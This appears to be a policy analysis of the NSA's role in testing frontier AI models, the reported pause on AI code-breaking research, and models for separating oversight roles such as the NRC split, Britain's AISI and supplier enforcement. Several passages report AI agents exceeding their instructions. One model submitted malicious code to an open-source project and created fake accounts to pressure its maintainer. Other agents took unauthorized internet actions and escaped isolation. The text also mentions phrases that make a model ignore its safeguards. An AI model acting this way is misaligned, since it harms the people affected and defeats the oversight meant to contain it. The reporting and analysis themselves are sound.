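A developer can refuse to hand anything over. The order states that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A participating developer can still release its model on day 31, even if the test results are alarming. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before they are sold, but both the May draft and the signed order ruled that out, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The government has other ways to stop a release, as Anthropic found ten days later when the government imposed the export restrictions.

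The benchmark measures only hacking. A model that was bad at breaking into computers but good at designing pathogens would presumably fall below the threshold.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump rejected the May draft, which had a 90-day limit, hours before the planned signing. He told reporters that he didn't want to do anything "that's gonna get in the way" of the American lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, reportedly led the opposition. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Sacks calling the final version's shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases".

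The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but Tech Policy Press compared the two texts and found that both were voluntary. According to BGR, the other notable change was that the signed order added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

Sacks had a point about the schedule. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and released Mythos 5 in June, about two months later. Under a 90-day review, the government could still have been testing Mythos Preview when Mythos 5 was ready.

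But a review that causes no delay helps safety only if the developer can fix what the testers find before the month is up. In the June dispute, Anthropic needed at most 18 days to train a filter against the Amazon researchers' technique and satisfy the government. If testers took ten days to find a similar problem, the repair would just fit within the month, but a fault that required retraining the model would probably take too long to fix.

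### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time, at the start of August, and the White House kept it private. An official said, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

Officials showed the framework to a larger group of companies on August 4, and people briefed on the meetings described it to Axios. It applies to closed models, which only their developers can distribute, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the models would sit in high-security environments, only some employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several offices would take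 part in the review.

These rules could keep the NSA from spying with a model it is meant to be testing. The order calls for requirements on the government's "use" of the models it receives. But outsiders don't know whether the framework limits the NSA to testing, who reads the logs, or what happens to an employee who breaks the rules.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Test results then apply to what the public will get, but the developer has probably already set a launch date and has little time left to fix problems.

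Smaller companies don't know whether the framework will apply to them, and the public doesn't know who the trusted partners are, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) pointed out. This matters even to businesses that will never build a model. A bank on the list could use a new model to find and fix its weaknesses before criminals get anything similar, while a bank that isn't on it might never learn that the list exists.

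Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that by mid-September the government had produced 132 pages with nearly all of the text blacked out. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, argues that keeping the criteria among a few powerful officials and companies invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. Her argument is strongest for the rules on access and partners, which the government could publish without revealing hacking methods.

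### Open models

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. On the day officials told the companies about this exclusion, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a security conference that he wanted the whole world to adopt American open models. He also argued that regulation would be out of date within 48 hours, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

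Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 when the government objected to it, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copies. Any restraint therefore has to come before the release.

There are practical reasons for excluding open models. A voluntary American program would not have reached the strongest Chinese ones. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Including only American open models would have burdened the companies that the White House hopes will compete with the Chinese ones. But that is a reason to keep the burden small rather than to skip the test. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told the industry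 they were considering adding open models later.

The NSA loses little from the exclusion, since it can download an open model on the day of release like anybody else.

### What "access to all the models" could mean

On August 27, NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba said that the agency wanted access to all the models and was "going to take advantage of that". The NSA both tests and uses models, and he didn't specify which he meant. Defense One noted that access could mean using a model through a company's service, running it inside a government environment, or attacking classified networks with it to find their weaknesses. The June order adds a fourth meaning, testing the model itself.

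| Kind of access | What the NSA gets | What safety gets |
|---|---|---|
| Using the developer's online service | Answers, subject to the developer's rules and filters | Little, unless the agency reports faults |
| Running a copy on a government network | Use on secret material, mostly out of the developer's sight | Little, unless the agency reports faults |
| Attacking its own networks with the model | A list of weaknesses to repair | Safer government systems |
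| Testing the model before release | Early knowledge of what the model can do | A warning, and perhaps time for a fix |

A company might agree to the last of these and refuse the second. OpenAI, which excluded the NSA from its Pentagon contract, might do so. But a company can't as easily accept one and refuse the other when an official simply asks for "access".

Even the last kind of access can serve both purposes. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a well-defended router, and they choose a router that the Chinese military uses. The test measures how dangerous the model is. The NSA would run the same test if it only wanted to spy, because it would learn how to get into the router if the model succeeded.

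Kosiba talked mainly about using AI, and most of his remarks sounded more like a customer's than a tester's. But he was speaking on a panel at an intelligence conference, so his remarks are weak evidence of what the agency is asking developers for in private. He did not name any company that had handed over an unreleased model, and it was unclear in late August whether the program was fully running.

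### What happened to the civilian tester

Before the order, most government testing of unreleased commercial models went through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies took part through a task force called TRAINS, so the NSA already had a way to contribute to tests without running them.

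By then, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test the models. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story.

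Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He also called the NSA's expertise "world-class" and wanted it to stay involved and work with CAISI.

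The center has published a little since then. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the reported instruction. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the AI company Scale published a test of chemistry risks it had developed through a partnership with the center. But a November Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the center has stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why the center had stopped.

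These reports would be consistent if the halt applied only to American models and the center could still criticize Chinese ones, though no official has confirmed this. In that case, the public could read about the weaknesses of models that American agencies avoid, but not of the models they buy.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. One left after four days in April, reportedly because officials pushed him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been filling in, according to Axios. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration was planning in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce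 Department. The same month, Trump gave Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the job of coordinating AI policy across the government.

All this weakens the case for CAISI as an independent alternative to the NSA. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Critics told the Associated Press that officials close to the president might soften its findings to please the industry, although others thought the move could bring it more money and attention. The center was also never entirely neutral, since its duties include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards and protecting American technology from foreign regulation.

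### Why the NSA is a sensible choice

The NSA breaks into well-defended networks as part of its work, so its staff can judge whether a model's attack would work outside a laboratory. If a test shows that a model can find a flaw in a program in ten minutes, someone who has spent years attacking such programs would know whether a human could have found it in an hour, and whether an intruder could do anything useful with it. The agency also knows from its spying which systems foreign hackers are trying to get into, and its staff have the clearances to discuss that intelligence.

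The NSA also has experience with isolated networks, which testers increasingly need. Nextgov/FCW reports that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August that agents it was testing took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July was also meant to be in an isolated environment. A network with no outside connection is safer for this work than a connected one that tries to block outgoing traffic.

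Secrecy also has real uses. A good hacking test may include unpatched flaws, and a published test can end up in a later model's training data, where a high score then shows only that the model has seen the answers. These reasons justify keeping the tasks secret, but they don't obviously justify hiding how the government sets the threshold or which models have crossed it.

Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and defense. He added that the Commerce Department should have a role too, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. Himes seems right about access, because an agency that defends the government's most secret networks should know what a new model can do before criminals start using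 it. But his argument supports including the NSA in the tests much more than it supports giving the agency's director authority over the result. The government could give the NSA early access and let somebody else decide which models count as covered.

### A label that nobody can contest

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected on the day of the signing that the voluntary part of the program starts too late. A developer can decline to hand over its model, he wrote, but "you can't decline the label." The NSA applies the label using tests the developer can't see, and the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

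The label has little formal effect because the developer can ignore the request that follows, but doing so may be hard in practice. TechTarget warned that participation might be an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts, and a source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The four main developers have all seen what happened to Anthropic, and all of them sell to the Pentagon or have tried to.

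The administration has also shown that it can make cooperation mandatory. In October it began requiring AI companies to report and fix security incidents, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The announcement mentioned no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

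The NSA's interest as a user could affect where it sets the threshold. The agency can ask for any model above the threshold a month early, so a lower threshold lets it request more models. A developer whose model only just qualifies would have no way to show that the agency had set the threshold too low. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that no outside expert can catch honest errors either. The officials the director must consult are some protection, but the order gives none of them a vote.

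Senator Mark Warner's proposed *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would fix part of this problem and make another part worse. NIST would keep a public registry of frontier models, and developers could contest the need to register. A board with members from several agencies and from outside government would work out which capabilities pose serious risks. But developers would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center their models, including the weights, at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. With the weights, the agency could run a model on its own machines without the developer's help, and the developer would have to trust that the agency was only testing it.

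### Who profits from the flaws

A hacking test can turn up two kinds of flaw that the NSA might prefer to keep to itself.

One is a flaw in other people's software. As with Mythos, the NSA can report the flaw or use it, but the 30-day period gives the agency a head start, because the trusted partners who might find and repair the flaw don't have the model yet. The order also created a clearinghouse, run by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse would be a natural place to send the test findings, but the order doesn't require the NSA to do so.

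Testers might also discover a flaw in the model, such as a phrase that makes it ignore its safeguards and reveal documents it has been told to protect. The developer would want to know at once. But if a foreign government's officials were using the same model to summarize their files, the NSA could use the phrase to read those files until the developer fixed the flaw. The NSA would therefore have a reason to delay telling the developer, which an agency that only tested models would not have.

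There is no public evidence that the NSA has withheld either kind. It also has a good reason to report faults in models, since American agencies and companies increasingly use them too. The officials from other offices who join the review may make it harder for the NSA to hide a finding, if they understand the results well enough to notice an omission.

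## The reported request to pause research on breaking encryption

In the fall of 2026, the NSA reportedly asked leading AI companies to stop using their models to look for ways to break encryption. This is the strongest evidence so far that an agency buying frontier models may also ask for restraint, since code-breaking is one of the NSA's main jobs and the research could have helped with it. The discoveries that led to the request are on the record, but only unnamed sources have described the request itself.

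### What the companies found

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank agree on a key using a method that relies on very hard mathematical problems. A large quantum computer could solve the problems most systems rely on today, so NIST has approved "post-quantum" standards built on different mathematics. Governments and companies have been slowly switching to them.

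AI has made the switch more urgent. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing its unreleased models, had found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the encryption now used online. The companies said the flaws don't affect the post-quantum standards and pose no immediate danger to the public.

The next day, VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies have not publicly confirmed that they believe this.

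The government first responded publicly on December 2, when the NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In its guidance, the NSA tells them to list the encryption they use and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. New purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027, and the deadline for the whole federal government is now 2030 instead of 2035 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

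The same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said jointly that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, wrote that it was critical that the companies "act responsibly" and that their cooperation with the government was essential to national security. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House circulated his statement alongside the companies' own.

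### Who asked, and who stopped

News of the pause came out over the course of a week. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics. The New York Times followed with news that the agency wanted both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, and Axios and Reuters published their own stories on December 6.

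VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration and writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. But Reuters' two sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, according to the version of the story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's work stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

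The four reports may not be independent, because the same few people may have talked to several of these news organizations. But the companies' public remarks fit the story. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such work and "who sees what when". His remark suggests that the government had been making such decisions, though it doesn't confirm a pause.

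How much research stopped is also uncertain. The NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to the New York Times report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). On November 30, when its research was supposedly on hold, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Anthropic may have finished the papers before the pause, or the request may not have covered them.

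The NSA may want longer-lasting limits too. Reuters' sources said it had shown the companies proposed rules that would:

- require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry
- limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in encryption with AI
- give the NSA a first look at significant code-breaking discoveries

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A government requirement for clearances would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

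### What the NSA denied

In its December 8 statement about protecting AI developers from foreign spies, the NSA also said it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to the text Lotz quotes.

The denial addresses the general charge that the NSA is slowing technology down, but does not mention cryptography, a request to any company, or new rules. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

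Taken literally, the denial contradicts the reports, because stopping a line of research slows at least one advance. But an official could consider it true if three companies had paused one project and carried on with everything else, or if the pause had already ended. The NSA did not say that it never asked anyone to pause, but this is only weak evidence that it did, since spy agencies often avoid confirming or denying specifics.

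### A limit on development

The request was to restrain development, rather than public release, foreign access or the agency's own use. A buyer would normally oppose restraint on development. The proposed rules would also limit what the public can do with models and, through the clearances, limit foreign researchers.

How much the NSA gave up depends on whether the small team kept working. If all the work stopped, the agency lost discoveries that it might have used against foreign codes. If a few researchers carried on and told the NSA what they found, it lost much less and had fewer competitors for the results. The team described in the New York Times and the proposed first look suggest that work continued in this way. But one of Reuters' sources said the leading American companies were at a virtual standstill, which suggests that it stopped. Nobody has reported that the NSA paused its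 own code-breaking.

The request may also have limited the danger less than it seems. In their joint statement, the three government offices traced the problem to the models' general ability to solve hard mathematical problems. A company that stops looking for weaknesses in encryption can still train a model that is better at finding them. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test for this ability before releasing their models. If the pause stopped those tests too, a company could release a model without knowing how good it was at breaking encryption. The companies are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks, but without such tests they would struggle to tell whether the safeguards work.

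### Three explanations for the request

The NSA may have been worried about everyone's encryption, which would explain why it warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. An agency that only wanted to read foreign messages would have had a reason to keep quiet, because messages become harder to read when systems switch to better encryption. A pause could give defenders time to switch before anyone discovers a practical attack.

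But the pause looks too short for that purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and federal agencies have until 2030. A pause would have to last years to protect the slowest organizations, and it would not bind researchers elsewhere. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. A Reuters source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate holds for code-breaking, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead.

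The companies seem to share some of these doubts. In their joint statement, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. They did not mention a pause, but they probably had one in mind.

Fear of theft is the reason for the request with the most direct support. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials worried that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on cracking encryption. A mathematical method would also be easier to steal than a model's weights, because it might fit on a few pages that an employee could memorize. Confining the work to a small team would reduce the risk, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models.

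The risk of theft doesn't explain everything the NSA reportedly wants. A customer who uses a commercial model to find a new weakness hasn't stolen anything, so the proposed limit on customers must be meant to prevent new discoveries. The NSA also doesn't need to see a result first to keep a Chinese spy from stealing it.

The agency's interest in code-breaking would explain the first look better. If the NSA learned of a weakness before the people who could repair it, it could use the weakness in the meantime. The public warning is weaker evidence against this motive than it appears, because new encryption doesn't protect messages somebody has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later, and it could do the same with theirs.

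The agency's past also makes people suspicious. *The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) describes Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating random numbers. In 2007, two researchers showed that anyone who knew a secret relationship between its parameters could predict its output. Leaked documents later described NSA efforts to influence commercial cryptography so that the agency could exploit it, and NIST moved to drop the method in 2014.

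That history justifies asking questions, but it doesn't show why the NSA made this request. Hinchcliffe, who opposes the proposed rules, accepts that the public record doesn't prove the new weaknesses are deliberate NSA backdoors. He also cites Anthropic researchers who, in October, reconstructed how the unexplained numbers behind some older encryption standards were generated and concluded that deliberate weakness was less likely than critics had thought.

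The three motives are compatible, and different officials may have had different ones. Fear of theft seems the best-supported reason for the pause, while concern for everyone's encryption explains the public warning. The case for code-breaking as a motive depends heavily on what the NSA would do with its first look. More evidence about how the arrangement works could help tell the motives apart.

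| What outsiders could learn | If the aim is to protect encryption | If the aim is to prevent theft | If the aim is to help code-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the pause | Important systems have switched | The companies' security passes an inspection | Nothing in particular, or the NSA has what it wants |
| What follows a first look | The people who can repair the weakness hear about it promptly | The finding stays on secure systems, and repairs go ahead | The NSA can keep the finding secret indefinitely |
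| Who may keep working | Anyone whose research helps defenders | Vetted staff in secure facilities | Mainly people who share results with the NSA |

The text of the request would probably answer at least one of these questions. For example, if the NSA told Anthropic it could resume the research after moving it to an isolated network, that would suggest the agency was worried about theft. Knowing whether the NSA has used any of the companies' findings against foreign communications would reveal the most, but the agency is least likely to disclose that.

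### The claim of a secret review

VandeHei also reports that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He gives no source for this and names no model, company or date.

There is some indirect support. Under the formal testing program created in June, the NSA has an opportunity to examine models before release. That same month, a government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed that the government was willing to pull a model back. But Anthropic had already released both models, and there is no public account of the NSA asking for the order. That case accounts for at most one or two of the "several".

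The encryption story is a little more informative. If the companies did pause in October and November, they followed an informal request for weeks before anyone reported it. They could have delayed a model in the same way, and the public would have had no reason to notice, because developers often keep planned release dates private.

A secret rejection is harder to reconcile with the June executive order, which gives the government no power to license models. Officials would have needed some other legal power or a developer's cooperation. A company might also have postponed a model for its own reasons while an official took the credit. The NSA denies that it slows technology down, which broadly conflicts with VandeHei's account, but it did not specifically address unreleased models. The name of one model, the date the government saw it and the change that followed would be much better evidence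 than anything now public. Without those details, the claim is too weakly supported to count as a record of restraint.

### What secrecy allowed and what it cost

Secrecy probably made the cooperation possible. According to VandeHei, the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer, and the talks stayed secret for months. A company that expected its warnings to leak might have hesitated to describe a weakness in encryption that banks and hospitals still use. By the time the NSA spoke publicly, the government had the support of eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, which urged organizations to upgrade.

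The public communication went less well. Urgent-sounding warnings came out on the same day as assurances that there was no immediate threat, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. By Saturday, an American official had told Caputo and colleagues that people "don't need to hoard food". Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

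That week, someone running a hospital's computers couldn't tell which systems were at risk, and replacing old equipment costs money. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal", but couldn't share all the details. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda tried to infer from the NSA's guidance which common methods were affected, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his conclusions. An attacker could make the same inference, so the secrecy gave less protection than the government may have hoped.

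Outsiders also can't judge whether the pause was a good idea. Independent cryptographers might have told the NSA that the pause was stopping work defenders needed, or that the danger justified a longer one. The proposed rules could leave fewer people able to make such criticisms. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

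There is good reason to hide the methods, since publishing them could help an attacker before defenders have switched, but this applies much less to the request itself. The NSA could say which companies it asked, what kind of research it wanted them to stop and when they may resume, without explaining how to break anything. VandeHei approves of what he calls "smart, proactive thinking" by the government, but he too finds it unclear why officials are hiding their heavier regulation of AI.

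## Ways to separate or check the two roles

Outsiders mostly have to trust the NSA to keep its jobs as user, protector and tester of frontier models from interfering with one another. Other institutions have faced similar conflicts, and some of their solutions might work for AI.

### Splitting the agency, as Congress did with nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 put one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of making nuclear weapons, developing civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Governing Legislation* describes this arrangement and the 1974 law that ended it. An AEC official who demanded an expensive safety feature also made it harder for the AEC to get reactors built.

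During the 1960s, a growing number of critics said the AEC's rules were too lax on radiation, reactor safety, the choice of sites and the environment. By 1974 this criticism had persuaded Congress to do away with the AEC. According to the NRC, people on both sides of the nuclear debate wanted promotion and regulation in separate agencies. Supporters of nuclear power had reason to want this, because a utility that wants to build a reactor near a town benefits if the town trusts the regulator.

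President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons and energy research before becoming part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) follows this split into the early 1980s, when the NRC and the Department of Energy both survived efforts to dismantle them.

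The NRC (2014) credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but the agency is assessing itself, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened only four years after it opened. Still, the split removed one conflict of interest, because safety inspectors no longer worked for an agency that promoted building more reactors.

A similar split for AI would let the NSA keep using models and protecting developers, while a civilian agency decided which models count as covered and reported the flaws it found. The civilian agency would have no use for early access or unreported flaws, which would remove the most obvious conflict in the June executive order. But the agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers, which the NSA could be slow to share.

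The AEC wanted an industry to grow, so it was biased toward lenient rules for everyone. But a spy agency that buys AI can also be biased toward strict limits on other people. A regulator that expects pressure to be lenient might not notice pressure to impose those limits.

The NRC can also refuse to license a reactor. The June order rules out mandatory licensing of AI models, so a separate tester would have to rely mostly on publishing its findings. CAISI is already separate from the NSA, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings.

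The 1974 split also did little about the government's own weapons work. The NRC doesn't regulate defense nuclear facilities, which the Department of Energy largely oversees itself. An AI regulator designed the same way would probably have some authority over models that companies sell to the public, but very little over what the NSA does with a model on a classified network.

### A civilian go-between in Britain

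Britain keeps AI testing and spying in separate organizations. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, answers to the Foreign Secretary. The two still have close ties. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that some of AISI's roughly 100 employees came from the intelligence agencies, and that it works with Britain's national security agencies on emerging threats. AISI's interim director in May, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. He has since left the post, and de Zoete and Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors in November.

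In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing. The NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to the model through AISI, according to Axios, but how that access works is not public. If GCHQ's analysts run Mythos themselves, AISI is in effect their supplier, but if they have to ask AISI's staff for results, AISI can see what they are asking for and turn down a request.

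AISI publishes quickly when it chooses to. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The main finding, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, was that Mythos was the first AI system to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, a task that would usually take a skilled human 20 hours.

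AISI has also published bad news about itself. In July, during AISI's own hacking tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI shut down every test within an hour of the alert. In October, AISI (2026) published an analysis of why the model had gone so far beyond its instructions. The findings reflected badly on AISI, Anthropic and a family of models that British intelligence reportedly uses. If GCHQ has any influence over what AISI publishes, it did not stop this report.

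This is fairly good evidence of independence, but it covers only what AISI chose to release. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it with certain government agencies and companies. A detailed recipe for getting anthrax instructions out of a chatbot, for example, should stay private. But the public can't tell whether AISI also holds back flaws that GCHQ would like to use.

AISI has been more open about conflicts of interest that involve companies. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Ties to an intelligence agency are harder to give up than shares, and an organization that tests hacking tools would lose a lot by refusing to hire people who used to work at GCHQ. A published rule would help more, such as a promise to report every flaw AISI finds in a model to the developer within a week, even if an intelligence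 agency would prefer to wait.

AISI's more immediate problem is getting access to models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand them and relies on the companies' goodwill. In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organizations without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI, which did test OpenAI's new Astra model that week.

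Later that month, the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before foreign partners got the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work. An agency that wanted a head start over its allies would have liked the request, although there is no public report that the NSA asked for it.

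A go-between like AISI would give the United States a tester that can publish its findings and still let intelligence agencies learn what a new model can do. It would not limit what the agencies do with the model afterwards. If the same body handles both safety testing and the agencies' access, some developers may hesitate to submit a model for testing, knowing it may reach an intelligence agency. GCHQ also had reason to worry in September, because a dispute over safety testing could have left it without access to the next model.

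### Letting the supplier enforce its terms

In August 2025, the Guardian and the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). The unit could replay and analyze millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank, according to Amnesty International.

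Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On August 15, nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) announced a review by an outside law firm, Covington & Burling. On September 25, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of the cloud storage and AI services it had been using.

Microsoft learned of the breach from the press. It promises customers that it won't open their files in this kind of investigation, and it kept that promise. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. These contained evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources "had information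 we could not access". The same promise protects a hospital's patient records, so Microsoft could not drop it just to investigate one customer.

Microsoft acted 50 days after the first report, but the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment, according to the part of the Guardian's story carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The unit lost a supplier, but there is no public sign that it lost the recordings or stopped collecting calls.

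Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups called on Microsoft to suspend all business that was contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military. Microsoft kept supplying the defense ministry with other products, and Smith said the company would continue protecting Israel from hackers. A supplier can therefore refuse one use of its technology and still cooperate with the same government on security.

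This would be much harder on a classified network. The Guardian's story depended on people who knew about the program and were willing to talk. An American who told a journalist about a classified NSA program would risk prison. Leaks still happen, but a developer can't rely on them to enforce a contract.

Microsoft could then compare the story with its own business records. A company that hosts a classified cloud presumably keeps similar records, but the developer whose model runs there may not see them. Such records would also reveal a large archive more easily than misuse of a model. Millions of recorded calls take up a lot of storage, but a model needs about as much computing power to read 10,000 Americans' messages as 10,000 foreigners'. A breach of the reported ban on using Mythos on Americans' data would therefore be hard to detect from billing records.

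Microsoft could also turn the services off itself. A developer can't do that to a copy on an isolated network, and under the no-disable clause in the June memorandum, agencies are to make sure that no supplier can. Supplier enforcement is therefore most promising where the company runs the service and the customer's work isn't secret. OpenAI may be capable of partial enforcement on the Pentagon's classified networks if, as it says, it runs and updates its own filters there. Even so, an agency that lost one model could turn to another supplier, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do.

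### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, leading AI developers began letting outside researchers work inside their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes these arrangements as giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

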